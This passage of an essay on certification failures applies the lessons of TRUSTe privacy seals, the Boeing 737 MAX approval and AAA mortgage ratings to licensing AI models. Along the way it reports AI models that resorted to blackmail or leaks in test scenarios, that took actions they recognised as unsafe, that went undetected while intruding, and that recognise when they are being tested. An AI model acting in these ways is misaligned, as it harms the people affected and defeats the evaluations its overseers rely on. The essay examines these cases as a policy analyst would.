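The tests of Mythos 5 missed serious misconduct in a single model. A certifier with many applicants has a further problem, because the least trustworthy firms may have the most to gain from a certificate. If they apply more often than other firms and the checks are weak, certified firms may be less trustworthy on average than uncertified ones. Economists call this adverse selection, and there is good evidence of it in the privacy seals that TRUSTe, an American organisation, sold to websites.

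### What TRUSTe certified

TRUSTe began in 1997 as a non-profit. According to *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009), reputable companies set it up because they preferred private certification to regulation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The FTC endorsed private seals in 1999. Microsoft displayed the TRUSTe logo beside its privacy policy, and eBay displayed it on its registration page.

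TRUSTe vouched for much less than a website's safety, though visitors could easily take its seal as a sign that the site was safe. TRUSTe (2006) wrote, in reply to an early version of Edelman's study, that certified sites complied with their own published privacy policies and gave consumers informed notice and choice. A site could comply with its policy and still bring visitors a lot of email. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and its policy allowed it to share email addresses with other companies. A tester who gave it an address received 485 emails a week.

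Websites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year and largely assessed themselves. TRUSTe relied heavily on users to report violations, but it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 on required a member to change anything. Edelman found only two certificates that TRUSTe had revoked in its first ten years. TRUSTe's terms barred users from relying on its certifications.

### Edelman's comparison

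To measure trustworthiness independently of the certifier, Edelman, an economist at Harvard Business School, used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed every program it found on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware, and checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

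He compared about half a million popular websites with the membership lists of TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, a rival seal run by the Better Business Bureau.

| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Almost 95% of the sites with the seal were still trustworthy, so a visitor who relied on it would usually have come to no harm. But the seal, which was meant to reassure visitors, should have made them slightly more suspicious.

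One innocent explanation is that certified sites tend to be complex, and complex sites can fail more of SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with forms or downloads. The difference shrank but remained statistically significant.

TRUSTe replied that its process was rigorous, saying that it rejected 12% of applicants and required every site it certified to change something first. It added that one of Edelman's four named examples had never held a seal and was listed as a member by mistake. Removing that site would hardly change Edelman's result. TRUSTe's better argument was that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy, and SiteAdvisor did penalise conduct that TRUSTe's rules allowed. Edelman thought SiteAdvisor's ratings were the right test anyway, because users seemed to treat the seal as a general sign of good business practice. If he was right about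 users, the seal could have been accurate within its scope and still have given false assurance. A reader commenting on TRUSTe's reply complained that TRUSTe had repeatedly excused members because the abuse involved software rather than a website, and reported finding no mention of this limit on TRUSTe's site.

BBBOnLine charged almost as much, up to $7,000 a year, but applicants had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. At the same rate as the rest, about seven would have been, and there would have been about a 7% chance of three or fewer. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimated effect of the BBBOnLine seal was negative, though again not statistically significant. Edelman's data show no clear adverse selection at BBBOnLine, but they are weak evidence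 that its seal identified better sites.

### Why a cheap seal attracts bad firms

A seal separates good firms from bad ones only if it costs the bad ones more to obtain. A good firm will buy the seal if its cost is less than the extra profit from displaying it, and a bad firm will stay away only if its cost is more than that profit. Both pay the same fee, so the fee cannot separate them. Scrutiny can raise the cost for bad firms, because a firm that sells its customers' addresses has to stop selling them, deceive the inspector or risk losing the seal.

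Suppose 100 of 1,000 websites are bad, and a privacy seal costs each site $5,000 in fees and paperwork. If displaying the seal earns every site $10,000, all of them buy it. Then 10% of the sites with a seal are bad, the same share as before, so visitors can't use the seal to tell good sites from bad ones.

Now suppose that half of the 900 good sites are so well known that customers already trust them. The seal would earn these sites only $2,000, so they do not buy it. The other 450 good sites buy it, and so do all 100 bad ones. About 18% of the sites with a seal are now bad, and every site without one is good.

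Rejecting some bad applicants may not be enough to reverse this. If the certifier rejected 30 of the 100 bad sites and no good ones, 70 of the 520 sites with a seal would still be bad, or more than 13%. TRUSTe's rejection rate is therefore compatible with Edelman's finding. But if the certifier's inspections added $1,000 of paperwork for every site and forced bad sites to give up practices worth $6,000, the seal would cost a bad site $12,000 and a lesser-known good site $6,000, so only the good sites would buy it.

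Firms should stop paying for a worthless seal once customers learn to ignore it, but Edelman suggests that this learning can take a long time if some users are naive or judge the seal by the sites that held it in the past. Later members then benefit from the reputation of the early, reputable ones. His historical data fit this explanation. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% two years later and 3.4% in January 2006. However, he had to judge past members by their current behaviour.

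### The missed rechecks

Checking new applicants does little if a firm can pass and then change its practices. TRUSTe told the public that it recertified every member annually, partly to catch new ways of collecting or using personal information. The FTC alleged in *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* that TRUSTe skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that after TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008, it kept recertifying clients whose privacy policies described it as a non-profit, some of them until 2013.

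TRUSTe (2014) said that the missed reviews were all for clients with multi-year agreements and made up less than 10% of those scheduled. Associated Press' *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers* (2014) reports that its chief executive, Chris Babel, said the company had reviewed "the vast majority" of these clients every other year. In November 2014, the FTC announced that TRUSTe had agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification process. The case concerned what TRUSTe had told the public about its reviews, and the FTC did not allege that the clients whose reviews were missed had mishandled anyone's data.

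A later case in New York involved TRUSTe's FTC-approved programme, which companies could use to demonstrate compliance with the federal law on children's online privacy. According to the law firm Hunton (2017), New York's attorney general alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan the children's pages of "most or all" of 32 customers' websites for outside tracking software. TRUSTe settled, and Babel said the investigation concerned the period before the FTC's order became final in March 2015. The attorney general had earlier accused four companies of allowing such tracking. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications* reports that three of them paid a total of $835,000, while Hasbro, a member of TRUSTe's programme, paid no fine. If Hasbro avoided a fine because of its membership, a poorly checked certificate had protected it from a penalty as well as reassuring its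 customers.

### From greenwashing to safety-washing

The word "safetywashing" is modelled on "greenwashing", which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. Adam Scholl proposed the term in a 2022 post, *Safetywashing*, arguing that as AI alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have reason to present their work as alignment. He gave the example of a company that wanted to train models to operate every kind of software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". A commenter on the post recalled hearing AI ethics researchers use the term in 2018.

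Safety-washing is harder to expose than greenwashing, because outsiders can measure a factory's emissions but have no agreed way to measure a model's alignment. Developers often cite benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) as evidence of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether these benchmarks measure anything other than general ability.

The researchers gave 26 chat models 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined the results into a single capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The score accounted for about 71% of that variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. On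 every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safety training | −31.4% |
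| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA were in effect capability tests, and Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The benchmarks that measured propensities were better at distinguishing safety from capability. A more capable model was better at recognising what was ethical, but also more inclined to flatter the user.

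A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are safer in that respect, and Ren and colleagues accept that some safety problems will shrink as models improve. They object to a developer taking credit for safety work when it has only trained a bigger model. A licensing body cares less about credit than about whether the model is safe, but it still has reason to worry, because a more capable model can do more harm if its propensities are bad.

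### What later research changed

Ren and colleagues studied chat models that are now old, and newer research has found more mixed results. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to say whether records of agents' actions are safe or unsafe. Its headline score correlated strongly with scores on a general knowledge test (0.76, where 1 is a perfect correlation), much as Ren and colleagues would have predicted. But the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised as safe hardly correlated with knowledge (0.16). Whether a benchmark appears to measure capability can therefore depend on how its designers calculate the score.

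A program that always answered "unsafe" would also get a higher headline score on R-Judge than five of the 21 real models. The score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of unsafe records that a model catches and the share of its alarms that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so the program would catch every unsafe record and 52.7% of its alarms would be correct, which gives it a score of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69.

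More capable models do not always get better safety scores. Among 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones were somewhat more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (knowledge had a correlation of −0.44 with safe behaviour), but the correlation weakened to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues expanded the group to 40. An apparent trade-off between two benchmarks also disappeared when they increased the number of models from seven to 18, which is a reason to be careful with any correlation based on a few dozen models. Safety scores do reflect something besides capability, since models from different developers scored differently even when their knowledge was similar.

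A weak model may also score well on a safety test simply because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, ranked safest of 18 models on this test, but it was among the worst at resisting hidden instructions and flagged 96% of R-Judge's safe records as unsafe.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also found that benchmarks rank the same models in contradictory orders, and that in several benchmarks agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway, as Mythos 5 did. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% tested only known, predefined risks and 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, which count a trivial lapse the same as a catastrophic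 one. Only 34% stated which risks they left out.

### How a benchmark licence could reward capability

Suppose a regulator licenses models that score at least 75 out of 100 on a set of safety benchmarks, but 80% of the score unintentionally reflects capability and only 20% reflects conduct. A model rated 50 for capability and 90 for conduct scores 58, so the regulator refuses it. A model rated 90 for capability and 50 for conduct scores 82 and gets a licence, although it behaves worse and could do more damage.

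Perfect conduct would raise the modest model's score only to 60, but raising its capability to 75 would bring the score to 78. Its developer would therefore get the licence by training a stronger model, which it probably wanted to do anyway. Like TRUSTe's fee, such a test is no harder for a reckless developer to meet than for a careful one, yet the licence would label the result as safety.

Developers may also influence which results a regulator sees. Benchmarks rank models differently, so an applicant free to choose among them could pick the ones that favor its model. It might even submit a different model from the one it plans to release. According to *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), reporting suggests that Meta may have improved its standing on one benchmark by submitting a specially tuned version instead of the one it released.

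A compulsory licence would avoid part of TRUSTe's problem with adverse selection. Well-known companies could do without the TRUSTe seal, but every frontier developer would need a licence, including the careful ones. Adverse selection could return if developers could choose their regulator, for instance by moving to the certified country with the most lenient one. It could also return in voluntary schemes, although the developers with the most to hide might prefer to stay out of those.

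### Whether a weak standard can raise the floor

Defenders of weak standards can reply that even a low bar excludes the worst applicants and makes others improve. TRUSTe made this kind of argument when it claimed that every certified site had to change something. Edelman's comparison does not refute the argument, because it cannot show how the same sites would have behaved without the seal. The reply is stronger for a compulsory scheme. If all 1,000 websites in the earlier example had to apply and the certifier caught 30 of the 100 bad ones, the share of bad sites among those allowed to operate would fall from 10% to about 7%. But 70 bad sites would still operate, and if a loss of vigilance increased the harm from each by more than about 43%, total harm would be higher than without the scheme.

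Certifiers also have to enforce the minimum standard after they issue a certificate, which TRUSTe often failed to do. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and publishing the complaints they receive. Outside scrutiny had some effect. A TRUSTe employee wrote in 2006 that some companies were no longer in the programme because Edelman had pointed them out.

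BBBOnLine's standard was fairly strict, so its record cannot show that a weak standard works, which is what the defenders need to show. The record does suggest that a certifier can charge fees similar to TRUSTe's and avoid clear adverse selection if it examines applicants more closely, although three bad sites out of 287 are too few to settle the matter.

Close examination was also slow. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 privacy certificates, and later closed the privacy programme to new applicants. The BBB's general reliability seal had about 50,000 members, who received less scrutiny, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy. Slow examination would be less of an obstacle for a body that licensed only frontier models, since few companies build them, but it would be a serious one for licensing the businesses that build products on those models. ControlAI's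 proposal would have regulators license many of these businesses automatically.

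## The Boeing 737 MAX: one country's certificate accepted by the world

The Boeing 737 MAX had a much better certificate than TRUSTe's seal, which was cheap and poorly checked. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, issued the certificate on 8 March 2017, nearly five years after Boeing applied, and airlines, pilots and foreign governments had good reason to trust it. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and the United States had recorded one airline passenger death in more than ten years.

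Two new 737 MAX aircraft then crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157. All 346 died. The FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote a longer and much angrier account, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which also draws on the Indonesian and Ethiopian accident investigations. The two accounts agree on most of what went wrong.

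### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous version's and sat in a different place, which changed how the aircraft handled. As the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. When the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too steep, this software moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

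The aircraft had a sensor on each side to measure the angle, but MCAS relied on only one of them at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally, and do so again after the pilots corrected it.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably at low speed near a stall, in which the wing loses lift. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Boeing did not update the safety assessment, because it considered high speed the critical case. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any version of the software after the one that worked only at high speed. The FAA certified the aircraft with a version two revisions after that one.

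Boeing considered sensor failures, but concentrated on what its engineers took to be the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. They judged this potentially catastrophic but extremely improbable, and did not try it in a simulator. Because they thought they had covered the worst case, they did not analyse a false reading from a single sensor, which seemed less severe but was much more likely. A false reading of this kind set off MCAS in both crashes.

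The safety assessment also relied on a generous assumption. Boeing rated an MCAS failure as "hazardous", so it had to show that the probability was no more than 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the probability of the failure by a 1 in 1,000 probability that the aircraft would be flying in certain conditions, so the failure itself could be as likely as 1 in 10,000 and still meet the standard. The reviewers thought the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights. Without it, Boeing would have had to show that the failure was a thousand times rarer.

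### Four seconds to react

Boeing relied on pilots to stop MCAS if it activated by mistake. The FAA advised test pilots to wait before correcting a fault, to allow for the time a pilot would need to notice it (often 1 second) and respond (3 seconds). Boeing assumed that ordinary crews would also respond within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser 1.08 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

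The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies that supported the guidance's assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds. The figure dated from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Test pilots also know which fault is coming and what to do about it, while a crew on a routine flight expects nothing to go wrong. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, weakens tests of AI models in a similar way.

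Boeing had direct evidence that four seconds was too short. In November 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing staff noted this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the company told the FAA, airlines or pilots, and the rules did not require it to. The chief project engineer said he did not know of the result until 2020. He had approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

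### Boeing employees as the regulator's examiners

The FAA, like most aviation regulators, lets manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, to cover the 737, 747, 767, 777 and 787. The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, and delegated more as the work went on. It kept the safety documents related to MCAS at first, but later delegated those too.

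Boeing paid these employees, but they were supposed to represent the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in 2016, a representative raised concerns about false readings and repeated activation. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA. At least four representatives knew of the ten-second test, and the committee found no sign that any of them reported it.

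Boeing also had a reason to make MCAS look unimportant. In 2013, its staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because emphasising that it was new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives agreed to the plan. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing described it in pieces across several documents that went to separate groups within the agency, so it was hard for anyone to see what the whole system could do. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

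Delegation and the rules for modified aircraft were both at fault. The reviewers thought a regulator could safely delegate a great deal if it stayed closely enough involved. The rules required Boeing to reassess only the parts it had changed and the parts those changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and no change had affected them, so they were not reassessed, although MCAS now depended on them.

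After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA each concluded that the certification had complied with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reasonably saw two crashes of a compliant aircraft as clear evidence that the regulatory system was flawed.

### How the approval spread

The 737 MAX carried its first paying passengers in Malaysia, two months after the FAA certified it. By March 2019, airlines around the world had 387 of the planes. Foreign regulators largely relied on the American certificate, under a system of mutual recognition that saves each country from repeating the whole assessment. The European regulator also did its own review and recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of single and multiple failures as part of the certification, but Boeing continued to treat the analysis as an internal document.

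Airlines relied on the approved training as well. The FAA decided that pilots who flew the previous 737 needed only a computer course, which the agency estimated would take about two hours, and no simulator session. Boeing had badly wanted this decision. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the decision was worth between $200 million and nearly $400 million to Boeing on that contract alone.

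Some foreign airlines asked about simulator training anyway. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that Boeing's chief technical pilot strongly opposed it and talked one airline out of it. The FAA's approval of lighter training made this extra precaution easier to argue against.

Pilots could not prepare for MCAS because Boeing had not told them about it. Within hours of approving the redesign in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

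The manual did describe an alert that would warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but on more than 80% of the aircraft the alert did not work. Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the first crash. The FAA had approved a design with a working alert, so most airlines were flying an aircraft that did not match its certificate.

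Boeing also assumed that 737 MAX pilots would be experienced on the previous 737, but some were not. The first officer of the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the 737 MAX, and Air Canada bought the plane without having bought earlier 737s. American airlines could employ only pilots with at least 1,500 flight hours, while some other countries required only a commercial licence for co-pilots. But inexperience cannot be the main explanation for the crashes, because the Lion Air captain had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours and the Ethiopian captain for more than 5,500.

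### The months between the crashes

The aircraft that crashed in Indonesia had nearly crashed the day before. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor, and on the next flight its false reading led MCAS to push the nose down. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain's maintenance report did not mention that they had used the cutout switches. The next crew countered more than 20 MCAS activations before the crash.

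On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual telling pilots to use an existing procedure for a stabiliser that moved out of control. A draft had named MCAS, but the FAA removed the name because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who specialises in how people work with machines, told the House committee that the order was clearly insufficient. It did not explain how MCAS worked, and the warning signs in the cockpit were significantly different from those of an ordinary stabiliser fault. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the order, once many had asked for information.

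In December, the FAA estimated that if the software was left unchanged, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people, even with the new instructions. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019.

A rough calculation suggests why this might have looked acceptable. If 4,800 aircraft fly for 30 years and 15 crash, there is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Suppose an average of 400 aircraft flew for the seven months until the fix, or about 233 aircraft-years. The expected number of crashes would be 233 / 9,600, or about 0.02, which is about a 2% chance of another crash.

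But the FAA's analysis assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly, which was much the same trust in pilots that the first crash had called into question. By the time of the analysis, a faulty sensor was known to have set off MCAS on two flights. One had crashed, and an extra pilot had saved the other. If half of crews failed to react properly, the expected number of crashes before the fix would be 50 times higher, or about 1.2.

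Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later defended the decision by saying "pilots are part of the system". In February 2019, the FAA described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the crashes.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review suggested that after a fatal crash, the FAA could accept only 10% to 25% of the normal level of risk while waiting for a fix. It also warned against relying on new instructions to pilots. After a 737 crash in 2005, the FAA had ordered crews to put on oxygen masks whenever a certain alarm sounded. An FAA inspector later flew with an American crew who heard the alarm and did not put on their masks.

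On the Ethiopian flight, a false sensor reading led MCAS to activate four times in about six minutes. China was the first major country to ground the aircraft, followed by the European Union and then Canada. That left the United States as the last major country still flying it, and the FAA grounded it on 13 March, three days after the crash.

The foreign regulators acted faster than the FAA, but they had let the aircraft fly for more than four months after the first crash. They may have lacked the information to ground it sooner. Under international rules, a country that helps another investigate an accident is not allowed to reveal the findings without permission. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that other countries therefore depend on the country that oversees the aircraft's designer to act in their interest, and that this country acts according to its own attitude to risk.

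### Reforms and foreign trust

The FAA appointed independent experts to evaluate the redesign of MCAS. The FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its own review. It let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors. A month later, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The law also requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf.

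AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the joint review as a blow to the FAA's long-standing primacy among regulators. The European and Canadian authorities still recognise American certificates, but they no longer treated the FAA's judgement of the 737 MAX as sufficient. They reviewed the redesigned aircraft themselves, waited until January 2021 to let it fly, and added some conditions.

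### What carries over to an AI licence

An AI licensing body would probably depend on applicants at least as much as the FAA did, since developers know their own models best and employ most of the people who can test them. The body could require developers to disclose any internal result that, like the ten-second test, contradicts an assumption in the application. It could also let developers' staff report such results to it directly, whereas Boeing's procedures required the FAA's representatives to try to settle problems within the company first.

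AI products also change much more often than aircraft. A developer might regard each new tool or longer task as a small extension of something the regulator had already approved. MCAS grew in a similar way, which strengthens the case for letting permission lapse when a model gains wider access. Any new assessment would have to cover parts of the system that haven't changed but now matter more. For example, if a developer lets a model send payments as well as draft them, the monitoring software may be the same, but a mistake it misses can now cost a customer money.

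Mutual recognition would make such mistakes more harmful. Suppose three countries each have a regulator that misses 40% of dangerous models. If they all accept the first regulator's decision, 40% of dangerous models reach all three countries. If each regulator examines the models independently, only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% get past all of them, and a regulator that refuses a model can warn the others.

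However, three regulators reading the same documents from the developer would not be fully independent. Suppose that 20% of dangerous models get past every regulator because the developer left out something important, and that each regulator independently misses a quarter of the rest. Each regulator still misses 40% of dangerous models, but now about 21% get past all three. Foreign regulators could have read every document Boeing gave the FAA without learning of the ten-second test. To reduce shared errors, at least one regulator would have to run its own tests or have access to the developer's internal records. Certifying countries instead of models, as Trager and colleagues propose, would not remove the problem, because other countries would still be relying on one regulator's work.

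The comparison with aviation has limits. Engineers understood sensors and stalls well and had established methods for analysing failures, even though Boeing did not apply them properly. An AI licensing body would have no comparable science of alignment. It would also lack the FAA's safety record, so the public might trust its licences less, which would reduce the false assurance. But the FAA's record was based on other aircraft, and it made people confident in the MAX, which the agency had not examined well enough.

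The failures of the 737 MAX were also quick and impossible to hide. Two similar crashes in five months convinced almost every regulator to ground the plane. A misaligned model might do harm that nobody notices or traces back to it, and even Anthropic did not notice its own models' intrusions at first. A licensing body that waited for a second disaster before suspending a model might therefore wait much longer than the FAA did. It could instead decide in advance which incidents would lead to suspension, and require that any estimate of the remaining risk not rely on assumptions the incident had put in doubt.

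Suspending an AI model would sometimes be easier than grounding an aircraft, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can often switch customers to an older version within hours. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, no regulator can recall it. Foreign authorities could ground the 737 MAX because each had kept the power to decide what flew in its own airspace. An international licence that obliged member states to admit every licensed model would take away their equivalent power over AI models. Member states could instead treat the licence as a minimum requirement, share incident reports as soon as they received them, and remain free to suspend a model before the licensing body decided.

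## AAA credit ratings: buyers who stopped checking

Foreign regulators and airlines relied on the FAA partly because examining an aircraft themselves would have been slow and expensive. The banks and funds that bought American mortgage securities before 2008 had a stronger reason to check what they were buying, since they stood to lose their money. Many employed analysts, but many still relied on grades from rating agencies, private companies that assess how likely a debt is to be repaid. The three largest were Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch.

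### What an AAA rating was, and what it allowed

A mortgage security gives its holders a claim on the payments from a large pool of home loans. Bankers divided each pool into slices, called tranches. The top slice was paid first and the bottom slice took the first losses, so the top slice could be fairly safe even if the loans were not. Rating agencies usually gave it AAA, their highest rating.

The lower slices were harder to sell, so bankers pooled them from many securities and divided the pool into new slices, creating a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official report, says the agencies rated most of a typical CDO AAA, although it consisted largely of slices with much lower ratings.

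The agencies were private, but American rules gave their opinions legal force. Banks have to fund part of what they own with capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. From 2002, a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home mortgages, but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA mortgage securities. A bank could sell its mortgages, buy AAA securities backed by similar mortgages, and need less than half the capital. Other rules barred money market funds, which people use much like savings accounts, from holding debt without a high rating. Many pension funds set similar limits for themselves.

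A buyer might have wanted an AAA-rated security because it believed the security was safe, or only because it needed the rating to satisfy a rule. In the second case, a buyer who doubted the rating had little to gain from investigating it.

### Defaults that were supposed to stay apart

The agencies had few records of how the newer and riskier kinds of mortgage performed, and hardly any from a time when house prices were flat or falling nationwide. Prices rose 89% from 2000 to 2006, according to *Opening Remarks of Chairman Phil Angelides* (Angelides, 2010), from the commission's hearing on ratings. While prices rise, a borrower who can't pay can usually sell the house or take out a bigger loan, so even bad loans seldom cause losses. The records therefore made the loans look safer than they would be once prices stopped rising.

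The models also relied on assumptions about how likely loans were to default together. Waldmann (2010), in *Find the Mistake*, discusses an example with 100 mortgages that each have a 5% chance of default. The tenth slice pays out in full if nine or fewer loans default, and otherwise pays nothing. If defaults are independent, the tenth slice fails 2.8% of the time, while the twentieth, which fails only if at least 20 loans default, fails about once in 10 million times.

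Suppose the loans all depend on the same housing market. In nine years out of ten, each loan has a 2% chance of default, but in the other year prices fall and the chance is 32%. The average is still 5%, so someone studying the loans one at a time would see no difference. But in the bad year about 32 loans default, and both slices almost certainly fail. The tenth slice now fails about 10% of the time instead of 2.8%. The twentieth also fails about 10% of the time, which makes it roughly a million times riskier than it seemed.

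Repackaging the slices made the ratings fragile even without a shared downturn. Suppose a banker takes the tenth slice from each of 100 independent pools and divides this collection in the same way. If each mortgage has a 5% chance of default, the new tenth slice should fail about 0.05% of the time. But if the true chance is 6%, the original slices fail 7.8% of the time and the new one about 25%. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) show that modest errors like this can give an AAA security a reasonable chance of default.

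The agencies had assumed that if one mortgage security went bad, another was very unlikely to go bad at the same time. Instead, large numbers of borrowers defaulted across many regions at once. The commission found that most CDOs had ratings from at least two agencies, which tended to agree. A second rating did little to help a buyer if both agencies had made the same assumption.

From 2000 to 2007, Moody's gave AAA ratings to about 45,000 mortgage securities, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Press Event on the Release of the Final Report* (2011). Only six American companies held the same rating a few years later. In 2006 alone, Moody's rated 9,029 mortgage securities worth $869 billion AAA, and it later downgraded 83% of them. The mass downgrades began in July 2007, when house prices had fallen only about 4% from their peak, so the ratings began to fail before any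 severe drop in prices. Many holders of downgraded mortgage securities eventually recovered most of their money, but holders of collateralized debt obligations did much worse.

### How far buyers relied on the ratings

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that investors relied on the ratings "often blindly", and that some had to use them. Wing Chau, who ran two firms that managed CDOs, told the commission that the ratings' stability and consistency had lulled him and many other investors. Citigroup's chief executive said that a large position in highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". A former Deutsche Bank executive whose team created CDOs said it was not his job to decide whether the assumptions in the agencies' models were right.

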